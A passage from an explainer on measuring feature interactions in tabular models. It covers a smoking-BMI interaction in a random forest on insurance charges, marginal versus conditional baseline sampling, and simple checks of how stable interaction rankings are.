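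Oh found the pattern in the third row in a random forest trained on real insurance charges. Oh measured the interaction part of smoking's effect by subtracting its effect alone from its effect in context, using baselines sampled from the training data. This interaction part averaged +7,198 dollars for seven smokers with a BMI of 30 or more and −8,804 dollars for smokers with a BMI below 30. The negative value means that smoking adds less to the second group's charges than it does on average. Smoking and BMI were the strongest pair by mean absolute value, at 3,464 dollars, followed by age and number of children at 899 dollars.

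When baselines are sampled from the data, the signed mean can be useless for every pair. If the features are independent, each of the four hybrids has the same distribution as the data, so all four outputs have the same average A. The second differences then average A − A − A + A = 0, whatever the model.

When features are correlated, explanations also differ depending on whether they use marginal or conditional sampling. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, treat this difference as separate from those that interactions cause. Their example is the model 3x₁x₂ + x₃ + 2x₄, in which x₂ and x₃ are +1 or −1 and x₄ tends to be higher when x₃ is. Splitting the data on x₂ gives x₁ a fixed slope of +3 or −3 in each region, which removes the disagreement due to interaction. Conditional sampling still credits x₄ with part of the effect of x₃, and only a split on x₃ removes that. The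 explanations fully agree only after both splits, which leave four regions with a quarter of the data in each.

In Oh's tests, switching from marginal to conditional sampling changed the ranking of features by their effect in context. The rank correlation between the two versions was 0.80 to 0.82 for the insurance data, but 0.47 to 0.58 for California house prices, where latitude and longitude are strongly correlated.

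An analyst can check how much the ranking of interactions depends on the baseline by scoring all the predictions under several fixed baselines and comparing the rankings, as described earlier for a single prediction. To check how much the ranking depends on which predictions are in the sample, the analyst can split the predictions into two random halves and compare their rankings under one fixed baseline.
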